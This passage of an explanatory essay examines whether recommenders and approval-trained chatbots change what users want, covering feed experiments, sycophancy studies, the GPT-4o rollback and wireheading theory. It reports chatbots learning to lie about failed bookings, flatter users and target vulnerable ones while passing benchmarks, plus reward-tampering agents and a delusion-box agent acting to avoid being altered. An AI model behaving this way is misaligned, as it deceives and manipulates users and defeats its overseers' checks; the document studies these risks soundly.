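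They reject habit as the main explanation because habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns, whereas these feeds changed across many categories. That argument is reasonable for what people watched but less convincing for when they watched, since someone who stays up late for a week may well keep doing so. Their own account also leaves a result unexplained. Over the following eight weeks, the share of celebrity entertainment in users' feeds rose by only 0.6% of its usual level, compared with 3.9% for games, which is odd if users had mainly discovered a taste for celebrities.

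The effect is also large enough to call for a replication. For people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, the researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% in the first week, after a single clip that was usually under thirty seconds long. They describe the effects as unusually large for such a small change to the feed. Their data cover only behaviour, and they leave open whether users were better or worse off.

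### Audits, reshares and twenty-three minutes of video

Researchers who can't experiment on a platform's users often audit its recommendations instead, sometimes with automated accounts that follow set viewing patterns. The results for YouTube are mixed. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes one study that found a filter bubble (a narrowing of what people see), especially for right-leaning users. Ledwich and Zaitsev's study of 800 political channels, also described in the survey, found that YouTube's algorithm favoured mainstream and politically neutral content over extreme material. In another study, YouTube's recommendations gradually replaced sad videos with happier ones.

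Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, also call the evidence mixed and complain that almost every paper defines the terms differently. Even if the audits all agreed, they could show only what the recommender offers, not how those videos would affect a person, because an automated account has no preferences to change.

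Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested real people on their imitation of YouTube, but for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The limited effects they found are good evidence that one evening on YouTube doesn't typically make someone an extremist, but much weaker evidence about what happens to a person who watches every evening for five years.

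Experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasted longer and also found no effect on political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, reports that showing people less reshared content didn't make the opinions they gave in surveys less polarised. In a related experiment during the 2020 US election, researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no detectable effect on attitudes, although people saw different political content and used the platforms less.

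Gauthier and colleagues suggest an explanation for this last result: the participants had already used the algorithm for a long time, and switching it off could not undo its effect on which accounts they followed. If the algorithm's effects wear off slowly, an experiment that takes it away from long-standing users will find little, however large those effects were. The X results fit this explanation, although they could also differ because the platform and its content were different.

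### How much of Russell's claim survives

Some of Russell's account of what click-maximising systems are doing to people has good support. Companies have built recommenders that give credit for later engagement, and at least one commercial feed has changed its users' opinions within weeks. The sleep-reminder experiment shows that a small change in what a recommender shows can be followed by months of extra use. But none of these experiments shows that people's wants changed in a way that made them easier to please, or that an algorithm adopted a strategy because it had this effect. Without that evidence, his account remains a plausible hypothesis.

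The sizes of the effects also lend some support to Freitas-Groff. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers behind the X experiment, told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that its effects on opinion were small by conventional standards. If tastes change as little in seven weeks as opinions did, a recommender has far more to gain over that period from choosing better posts than from changing users' tastes. But Widmer added that people have been using algorithmic feeds for years.

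Small effects can matter a great deal if they accumulate. Suppose each session on a video site moves a person's views by 0.001 standard deviations. A simple comparison between two groups of 4,500 people each has a margin of error of about 0.04 standard deviations, so it would almost certainly miss the effect. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the YouTube study, acknowledges practical limits on the effects academic experiments can detect. A null result from one session is compatible with either a large or a small long-run effect. If the shifts simply added up, a thousand sessions would move the person by a full standard deviation, but if a tenth of the accumulated shift faded between sessions, the total would never exceed 0.01 standard deviations.

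The first possibility is worth taking seriously. The University of St.Gallen's account of the X study suggests that political identity may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (2026) draws on an older theory about television, which holds that media influence people through long immersion rather than through any single programme. The paper also cites a meta-analysis that found links between social media use and people's attitudes in several areas. These links don't establish cause, since people with certain attitudes may choose to spend more time online.

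Comparing individuals can also miss effects on a whole network. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a model of who retweets whom to simulate a switch to chronological feeds on X. The simulated debate became consistently less divided into camps, even though the field experiment had found no significant effect on individuals' partisanship or hostility. This is a prediction about behaviour, so it doesn't show that anyone's preferences would change. In a real experiment, a recommender that learns from everybody may also pass some of the treatment's effects on to the control group. Luo and colleagues note that this would make their estimates too low.

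Even if recommenders do change people over several years, they may not have learned to do so to get later clicks. The system that Ie and colleagues tested on YouTube counted engagement only up to a fixed number of days. It received no credit for engagement after that limit, so it could learn a slower strategy of changing users' tastes only if the early steps also increased engagement within the limit. Otherwise, a slow drift in tastes could be a side effect of recommending what gets engagement this week. The result might be the same for the user, but changing the limit would affect a side effect differently from a learned strategy.

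## What happens when chatbots are trained on users' momentary approval?

Companies that run recommenders mostly infer from clicks whether users are pleased, but companies that run chatbots can ask them, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and then train the chatbot to write replies that win more approval. One likely result is *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Many people already enjoy agreement, so a sycophantic chatbot can please them without changing what they want. There is a good deal of evidence of sycophancy, but much less evidence that using such a chatbot for weeks changes what people want.

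### From a thumbs-up to a reward

The language model behind a chatbot first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then trains the models behind ChatGPT on examples of ideal replies, and after that by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each reply the model writes. The signals measure, among other things, whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. How the finished chatbot behaves depends on the weight given to each signal.

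Companies have usually measured approval by paying annotators to judge replies. A second program, the *preference model*, learns to predict those judgements, and its predictions become the reward. Users' ratings are an attractive alternative because they cost the company nothing and may help it tailor replies to each person.

A user's thumbs-up comes close to the real-time objective because she gives it by the standards she has at that moment. But the formula for real-time reward scores the result by the preferences she has before the agent acts ($\theta_t$), whereas her thumbs-up reflects her preferences after the reply has affected them. Suppose she asks a chatbot to book a flight and the booking system fails. If the chatbot persuades her that the trip was a bad idea, she may thank it for the advice, and it then benefits from having changed what she wants. The music app needed more than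 eight sessions to benefit from converting its jazz listener, but a chatbot scored after the change can benefit with a horizon of one exchange.

Like a click on clickbait, a rating given straight after a reply also leaves out any trouble that the reply causes later.

The incentive also depends on who rates the replies. When a paid annotator does, the user's satisfaction doesn't affect the score, so the chatbot gains nothing by changing the user. The chatbot also usually has no information about the annotator, so training can only favour tricks that work on annotators in general. When the user gives the rating, the conversation contains many clues about the rater, so training can also favour tricks that work on particular users.

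### A chatbot trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot would learn from users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved acceptably in almost all their test conversations. In each round, the chatbot talked to users simulated by language models. The researchers then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely, and began the next round with the updated chatbot.

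The researchers chose four situations in which they expected ratings to reward bad behaviour.

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit the user was drawn to | To encourage the habit |
| Help with a booking | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to put the user off booking |
| Advice on a risky action | The user's good mood after taking the action | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
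| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the original model.

Only some of this behaviour involves changing what people want. In the therapy and political conversations, the users made their wishes clear at the start and the chatbot went along with them. Falsely reporting a successful booking deceives the user without changing what she wants. But a user who no longer wants to travel has become easier to please, because the failed booking no longer disappoints her. The advice conversations also reward influence, because a user who was undecided about a harmful action gives higher ratings after taking it. Williams and colleagues built that reaction into the simulation and call the set-up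 unrealistic.

It is also unrealistic to assume that everyone in a therapy-style conversation rewards harmful encouragement, so the researchers ran that situation again with a mix of users, most of whom preferred responsible replies. The background information described the susceptible minority as gullible or overdependent and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and respond appropriately to everyone else. It still did this when the descriptions didn't present the susceptible users as gullible.

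Suppose each user gives 1 to the kind of reply she likes and −1 to the other kind. A chatbot that replies responsibly to everyone averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and one that encourages everyone averages −0.96. Only a chatbot that tells the two groups apart and gives each the replies it likes averages 1, the maximum. Training on approval therefore favors targeting even such a small group, but a company might not notice, because targeting raises the average rating by only 0.04 over replying responsibly to everyone.

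Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the tests contained few of the cues that set off the harmful replies.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies, the first of which was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. In the therapy conversations, this did little to reduce the harm, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's benchmark scores, which could have given a developer false confidence.

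They also had another language model remove conversations with harmful replies before each round of training. This often helped, though no version of the filter was clearly the best. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. Users might never notice this steering, whereas they would eventually have discovered the lies.

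The study's conversations lasted only one or two steps. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. The study therefore can't show whether a chatbot would learn to shape a user's tastes over weeks. Its users were also simulated, so its relevance depends on whether at least a few real people reward harmful replies.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

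In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally showed what can happen with real users when it updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April. By 27 April the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It later acknowledged that the updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

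OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A longer statement, dated 2 May, said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift.

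So ratings were one suspected cause among several, and OpenAI published no figures showing how much each contributed. This is the company's own account, but it describes the mechanism Williams and colleagues had simulated a few months before.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test specifically for sycophancy and released the model based on the positive results. Its user trials look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These mostly measure the same momentary approval that OpenAI had used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass.

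In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help reduce flattery that users tire of, but, as with recommenders, optimizing over a longer period could also reward chatbots for changing what users want. The episode provides no evidence of whether this happens, because the update was in use for only a few days and OpenAI did not report whether users' wants had changed.

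### Do people approve of conversations that harm them?

Experiments confirm that people approve of chatbots that agree with them, even when the agreement makes their judgement worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often. The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some participants talked to a sycophantic chatbot and the others to a non-sycophantic one.

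People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In a companion experiment, 804 people each read an invented conflict and one reply, and sycophantic replies again scored 9% higher for quality.

The study shows that flattery appeals to tastes people already have, but because each participant took part only once, it can't show whether the taste for flattery grew. Participants were less willing to apologise, but this change in intention may simply follow from their new belief that they had done nothing wrong.

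People also choose agreement when they can compare it with something else. In one of the studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without being told which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. People who picked it were more likely than the others to say they chose their chatbot because it understood them best, but no more likely to say they chose it because it gave the most useful advice.

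Ratings from actual use fit the same pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used a language model to flag conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a thumbs-up more often than average.

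The results differed when the conversation showed signs that harm had already happened. The share of positive ratings was still above average when people had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's suggestions against their own values. People in the second group often expressed regret, such as by telling the chatbot that a message it had drafted "wasn't me". People can report a harm in a rating only if they have already noticed it, and those who have come to believe something false usually haven't.

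These data are limited because users choose which conversations to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a better reply. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations, only about one in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would show the same bias as users. The model picked the best of up to 32 candidate replies to each of 360 invented prompts, which were designed to get a chatbot to take over a person's judgement. This selection had little effect on the rate of such replies in either direction. A reward based on broader criteria than users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings may therefore avoid encouraging this behaviour without doing much to discourage it, although the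 program that classified the replies was inconsistent.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Researchers can find out whether people's wants or standards change only by following the same people over time. The evidence comes mainly from two randomised trials, which lasted three and four weeks.

The main study by Ibrahim and colleagues included 1,364 US adults. Some used no chatbot, and the rest each had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. They discussed personal matters, and often they were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. All three chatbots used the same GPT-4o model with different instructions or extra processing.

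By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for people with the neutral chatbot. The difference appeared early on, and the question was about the particular chatbot each person had been using, so the sycophantic chatbot may have suited people's existing tastes rather than changed them.

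Satisfaction with other people is better evidence of a change in standards. It averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, although the two groups spent similar amounts of time with others. In a separate study of 592 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot led participants to expect that a friend, relative or partner would take slightly more effort to understand them. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that effortless understanding makes people expect more of human relationships.

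If so, the chatbot made people harder to please, at least for their friends. That could still benefit a company that counts visits, since a chatbot becomes more attractive as the alternatives become less satisfying. But the effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The people without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, so they can't serve as a baseline for measures taken each week. The comparison therefore shows the effect of sycophancy relative to a neutral chatbot, but not how people would have changed with no chatbot.

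One result does resemble people becoming easier to please. Participants felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot over successive sessions, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations, so they were rating the same behaviour more highly. Feeling understood also rose in the neutral group, though more slowly. Other measures, such as mood after the conversation, stayed flat or fell slightly.

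### Four weeks with a companion

A chatbot might also gain approval by acting like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal calculations to make five versions, on a scale from −1 to 1. The version at −1 was cold and formal, while the one at 1 was warm, talked about its supposed feelings and tried to build a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to a version, and each talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

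The researchers measured *liking*, how enjoyable people found the conversations, separately from *wanting*, the desire to seek them out or continue them. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people came to like the relationship-seeking versions less than they had at first and the cold ones more.

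Wanting didn't fade in the same way. People's sadness when conversations ended was about 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions, and it increased over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. People who had used relationship-seeking versions also scored about 6 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers before the trial. In a separate trial with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect on this intention a month later.

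This is the most direct evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can change later wants, because the intention concerned AI companionship in general and the researchers had measured it beforehand. The evidence from people's behaviour is less clear. At the end of the month-long trial, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. The odds of choosing this were twice as high as after a single conversation, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two trials. Within the month-long trial, people's choices didn't differ significantly on average between the warm and cold versions.

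The new wants weren't easier to satisfy. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and estimated that relationship-seeking behaviour added one person to this group for every 23 exposed to it. The month of use also had no detectable benefit for participants' emotional or social health. A chatbot rewarded for the rating of each conversation would lose some of its advantage as people got used to it, while one rewarded for return visits might continue to gain. The clearest case of people becoming easier to please involved the *cold* versions, whose ratings rose over the month although their behaviour didn't change.

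In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt more understood by their chatbot as the weeks passed, but in this one a combined measure of feeling understood and connected fell for every version. The two trials used different models, topics and questions, so it isn't clear which result would hold more widely.

The researchers fixed the chatbot's behaviour in advance in both trials, so it didn't learn from people's approval. The trials test whether people change, but not whether a chatbot would learn to change them through training. Kirk and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about where training may lead. They scored 100 language models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the models had become more relationship-seeking, by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model corresponded to about 0.3 on the trial's scale, while engagement, attachment and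 demand for future companionship all peaked at 0.5. The researchers suggest that current chatbots may be so sociable because they were trained on approval in single conversations, when such behaviour is most appealing. The trend alone can't confirm this, because companies may also have made their chatbots friendlier on purpose.

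## Is making a person easy to please a form of wireheading?

A company that scores a chatbot by its users' ratings is using those users to measure how good its replies are. A chatbot that raises its score by changing those users looks a lot like a machine that tampers with its own sensors. AI researchers call this *wireheading*, which means obtaining reward by acting on the process that produces the reward signal instead of achieving what the designers meant the signal to track. Changing a person whose reaction is the score fits the first half of this definition. Whether it fits the second half depends on what the designers wanted her reaction to track, which they may never have decided.

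### From rats to the delusion box

The term "wireheading" comes from experiments on rats. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner ran a wire into the pleasure centre of a rat's brain and let the rat send a current through it by pressing a bar. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, recount that the rats quickly became addicted to pressing the bar and forgot to eat and sleep. Eating normally gives a rat pleasure and keeps it alive, but the wire supplied only the pleasure.

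In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave an idealised AI agent the same opportunity. Their *delusion box* sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with another. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can program the box to give it the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

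The agent may not be sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau show that it will use the box, at the latest, once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above

$$\frac{1}{2-\bar r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves it alone. An agent that expects 0.4 will use the box once it is more than 62.5% sure, while one that expects 0.9 may wait until it is about 91% sure. The music app was in a similar position, since it had less reason to convert a listener it could already please.

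A goal-seeking agent also uses the box, to give itself observations in which it has reached its goal, and a prediction-seeking agent uses it to make its observations predictable. Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau consider, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has written itself.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the rat experiment, because in both cases an action directly raises the reward signal. Ring and Orseau compare their reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, except that the agent can still reason and receive information about the world. It may well need these abilities if the environment can also rewrite its program. In that case, they argue, under reasonable conditions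 the agent will behave as though its only task were to survive, since it already has maximum reward and can lose it only by being altered.

### What an agent can tamper with

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the reward an agent observes from the *intended* reward, which would encourage the agent to do the task its designers want done. An agent tampers with its reward when it inappropriately influences the process that produces the observed reward, and it can do this at several points in that process.

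An agent can alter the *reward function*, the program that turns information about the world into a number. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run any code by making certain moves in the game, so a capable agent might use it to set its own score.

Developers often train the reward function on human feedback, and an agent that interferes with this feedback changes the function indirectly. Everitt and colleagues call this *feedback tampering* and count it as a kind of reward-function tampering. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to send itself an update that always gives the maximum reward.

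An agent can also leave the reward function alone and tamper with its *inputs*. For example, a self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. The reward function still works correctly, but it receives false information. The delusion box is an extreme case.

An agent may keep working after it tampers with its reward. In a small grid world from Everitt and colleagues, the designers want an agent to bring diamonds to a goal area and leave the rocks where they are. The agent can set the reward for each type of object to 1 or −1 by stepping on certain tiles. A standard agent's best plan is to set both rewards to 1, then collect both rocks and diamonds. Similarly, the music app converts its jazz listener to pop and continues to play her songs.

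### The person as part of the measuring process

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from 2016, has a model that helps to locate a person in this process. In simplified form, the agent's reward is

$$r = d(u(s)).$$

Here s is the state of the world, u is a judge's evaluation of it, and d is whatever happens to that evaluation on its way to the agent. Suppose a chess judge awards 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent can earn 1 by winning, which changes s, or by rewiring its sensor to report 1 whatever the judge decides, which changes d. The paper keeps u fixed, but an agent that could influence the judge could also change u, for example by persuading the judge to count draws as wins. For the music app, s includes the song that is playing, u is the listener's taste, and d is the system that records her clicks.

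*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) quotes a 2016 warning by Dario Amodei and colleagues that wireheading is particularly concerning when a human is part of the reward loop, because the agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

In his 2012 paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Bill Hibbard had already described the more specific incentive to make people easier to satisfy. He imagines a powerful AI system that has learned a model of every human. To evaluate a possible future, the system has each modelled person rate her recent experience from 0 to 1, using the values she would have in that future, and averages the ratings. Hibbard points out that the system would therefore have an incentive to modify people's values "so that they can be more easily maximized".

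Scoring each moment with $\theta_t$ creates this incentive. Hibbard's solution was to have people as they are now rate the future, which corresponds to using $\theta_0$. He also fixed the list of people whose ratings count, because the system might otherwise create new humans who were easier to satisfy. The changing audience in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation was a milder version of that problem.

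In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) calls altering people in this way another form of wireheading, and gives one of his own proposals as an example of the mistake. In 2001 he had suggested that AI should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and use it as a reward. By 2014 he thought such a system might alter people to make them express more happiness. An illustration in the book shows an agent that earns reward by helping a person, then operates on the person's brain so that the agent gets the reward whether or not it helps.

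The general worry is older than the 2012 paper. Hibbard credits Marcus Hutter with discussing in 2005 how an AI system might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015), Hibbard used the term *self-delusion* for an agent altering its own observations and *corrupting the reward generator* for an agent altering the people who supply its reward. In a 2019 retrospective, he recalled that the 2012 paper won a prize for AI safety research and was then largely forgotten. He regarded Russell's similar ideas in *Human Compatible* as a form of vindication.

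### How a person differs from a sensor

The car's GPS receiver wrongly shows that the car has arrived, and a passenger can discover the error by looking out of the window. The converted jazz listener's click is accurate, because she does like the song. Checking the click against a second measure, as an engineer might check a suspect sensor, wouldn't reveal an error, since a survey or a long conversation with her would also show that she likes it. Whether satisfying her new taste does her any good is a separate question, which depends on what makes a life go well.

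A GPS receiver also has a correct reading, the car's true position, so an engineer knows what a repair should achieve. It is less clear what repairing a person's preferences would mean. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) considers agents that override what people want, through propaganda, drugs or even coercive brain surgery, and calls the extreme cases human wireheading. According to the paper, everything a person does after such an intervention fits two interpretations. She may be rationally pursuing new preferences, or she may still have her old ones while the agent forces her to act against them.

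The change in the jazz listener's taste is even harder to correct, because her taste for jazz also came from what she happened to hear. Restoring it would take another run of songs she dislikes, against her present wishes. A designer could instead aim for the preferences she would have if she knew all the music available, but those might not be settled either, since she might come to love jazz or pop depending on which she heard first.

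Another difference is that a person can be wronged. Fooling a GPS receiver harms the passenger who relied on it, but when the measuring instrument is a person, tampering with it may harm her too. She can object to a change in advance even if she knows she would be content afterwards. In his 2013 note, Hibbard explains that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he values his health and his relationship with his wife, and addiction would make him stop valuing them. He was explaining how to design an agent that wouldn't wirehead, but by the same reasoning, anyone who values such things can object to being made an addict without being asked. A person can also consent to a change, as people do when they sign up for lessons.

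Finally, changing a person usually gives an agent less reward than a delusion box would. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, an agent that visits a certain tile can replace its reward with the largest number the program can safely use, about 10<sup>16</sup>. After turning its listener into a pop fan, the music app still gets at most 1 per session, and it has to play songs she would like. Its reward is independent of the service it provides only if she comes to approve of whatever it does, as in Hibbard's brain surgery illustration.

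### Where does the reward function end?

Kasirzadeh and Evans deny that user tampering is reward tampering. They admit that it seems intuitive to call it that, because the user's response decides whether a recommendation earns a reward. But in a typical recommender, the reward function is code that turns clicks into numbers, and this code stays the same when the user's interests change. They treat the user as part of the environment, and the user's interests help determine what happens after each recommendation. They call changing those interests *transition tampering*, because it alters how the environment moves from one state to the next.

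They also point out that the idea of reward-function tampering assumes the reward function has an intended setting that doesn't depend on the agent. In the grid world, the designers want diamonds whatever the agent does. A user's interests have no such setting, because recommendations can change them.

Carroll and colleagues instead put the person's preferences inside the reward function, as the θ in $R_\theta$. Both descriptions can fit the same app. After her conversion, the listener clicks on 90% of pop sessions. Kasirzadeh and Evans would treat this as a fact about the environment, in which a pop session now leads to a click 90% of the time and a click always earns 1. In Carroll and colleagues' description, it is a fact about the reward function, which now gives a pop session 0.9 on average. If the app has the same information in both cases, any given policy earns the same expected total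 under either description, so the incentive to convert her is the same.

The label therefore depends on where the modeller draws the boundary. Everitt and colleagues accept this for reward-function tampering in general. They say it can't be identified from a standard model of states, actions and rewards. In their grid world, stepping on certain tiles counts as tampering only because the designers interpret those tiles as settings of the reward function and assume that the agent won't touch them. They also allow the reward process to include people. They would say that social media algorithms already tamper with their reward process if their task is to serve useful content and they influence users' emotions to get more likes.

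The choice of boundary still matters to the remedy. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from the more familiar kind of reward hacking, in which the measure works as designed but captures the goal badly. That kind is fixed with a better measure, while wireheading is fixed by preventing the agent from controlling its reward signal. If the measure is only the click counter, then converting the listener is ordinary reward hacking, and protecting the counter wouldn't help. If the listener is part of the measure, the app would have to be unable to affect her, which would make it useless.

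Kasirzadeh and Evans reach a similar conclusion about several published remedies for reward-function tampering. The remedies assume that the hidden settings of the reward function don't affect the next state of the environment. A recommender can't satisfy this assumption, because the user's interests affect the clicks it records.

Their argument works best for a reward function that never changes, such as a click counter. It is weaker for a chatbot whose preference model the company keeps retraining on users' ratings. If the chatbot changes what its users like, their new ratings will change the preference model, and so the reward function. This is feedback tampering if the designers assumed that the chatbot would not influence the ratings, even if the users are part of the environment.

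Even once the boundary is drawn, whether this is wireheading depends on what the designers wanted to measure. Suppose the music app had an instrument that perfectly measured the listener's satisfaction at each moment, and the app couldn't interfere with it. Under the real-time reward objective, the app would still gain by converting her, and every reading would be correct. If the designers wanted to measure her satisfaction at each moment, the app would have achieved what the signal was meant to track, so this wouldn't be wireheading. But if they wanted to measure how well the app served the tastes she arrived with, converting her would raise the readings without achieving their goal. Protecting the instrument better wouldn't help in either case. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* makes the related argument that an agent whose rewards match a person's true utility can still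 change her preferences in harmful ways.

### Five ways to get a click

The comparison with wireheading is easier to judge in specific cases. Suppose the music app gets its reward when the jazz lover clicks to approve a session, and it can get this reward in five ways.

| What the app does | Is the approval really hers? | Does it still depend on the music? | Is there a correct reading to restore? |
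|---|---|---|---|
| Records a click she never made | No | No | Yes |
| Sells her an ordinary track as a rarity | Yes, but from a false belief | Partly | Yes |
| Stimulates her brain | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Gets her to accept poor recordings | Yes | Less than before | Unclear |
| Teaches her to enjoy pop | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

*Faking a click* is plain sensor tampering. The app changes d in the formula without changing the music or the listener. An engineer who found the false entry could correct the record by deleting it.

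*Deceiving the listener* is different because she really does click. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that tapes pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. The camera works normally but records misleading images. The listener who believes the false label is in a similar position, so if she counts as part of the measuring process, the app has tampered with the inputs. The correct reading is also fairly clear, since it is what she would think of the track if she knew what it was. The comparison with wireheading works well here, although it leaves out that the app has lied to someone.

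In the *brain stimulation* case, a device gives her pleasure whenever the app is running, whatever it plays. She is like the rat, and the app is like the agent with the delusion box, because its reward no longer depends on its music. Her pleasure is real, so a designer would have grounds for calling the signal false only if the aim was for her to enjoy the music, not just to feel pleasure. Most people who build music apps presumably have that aim, which is why this seems such a clear case of wireheading.

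*Lowering her standards* is more like changing the tiles in the grid world. Once she has learned to put up with poor recordings, the app can earn reward for work that previously earned none, but it still has to do some work. This differs from brain stimulation partly in degree, because the lower her standards fall, the less her approval depends on what she hears. If she came to approve of everything, the app's reward would no longer depend on its service, just as if it had used the device.

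*Teaching a new taste* can raise the app's reward in the same way. In his 2015 paper, Hibbard proposes measuring how much more people value the same events after the agent's action than they would have before it. Five pop sessions are worth 4.5 by the converted listener's new taste and 0.5 by her old one, so the measure is 4, all of it due to the change in her. The measure would be zero for a faked click, which leaves her values alone, and positive for lowered standards. But like the penalty in the circle simulation, it doesn't separate good changes from bad ones, so it would be positive for good teaching too.

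Her ability to judge the music doesn't settle the matter either. A listener who has learned a lot about pop may be better at telling good songs from bad ones, so her approval could be a better guide to the music's quality than it used to be. But the app might still have changed her without her agreement.

Everitt and colleagues' definition distinguishes some cases of teaching from tampering, because it depends on whether the agent has broken a condition that its designers assumed would hold. Changing the listener's taste is the task if she signed up for a course in pop music, but the same five sessions are tampering if she subscribed to hear jazz and the designers assumed that her taste would be left alone. To call the jazz case wireheading, we first have to decide that the app was supposed to serve the taste she came with, so we can't use the word to prove that it should have.

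## Do desire theories of welfare recommend planting easily satisfied desires?

Whether the jazz listener is better off as a contented pop fan depends on what determines her *welfare* (or well-being), meaning how well her life goes for her. According to *desire-satisfaction theories*, her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. These theories seem to imply that anyone could benefit her by giving her new desires that are easy to satisfy. Philosophers have argued about this implication since at least the 1980s.

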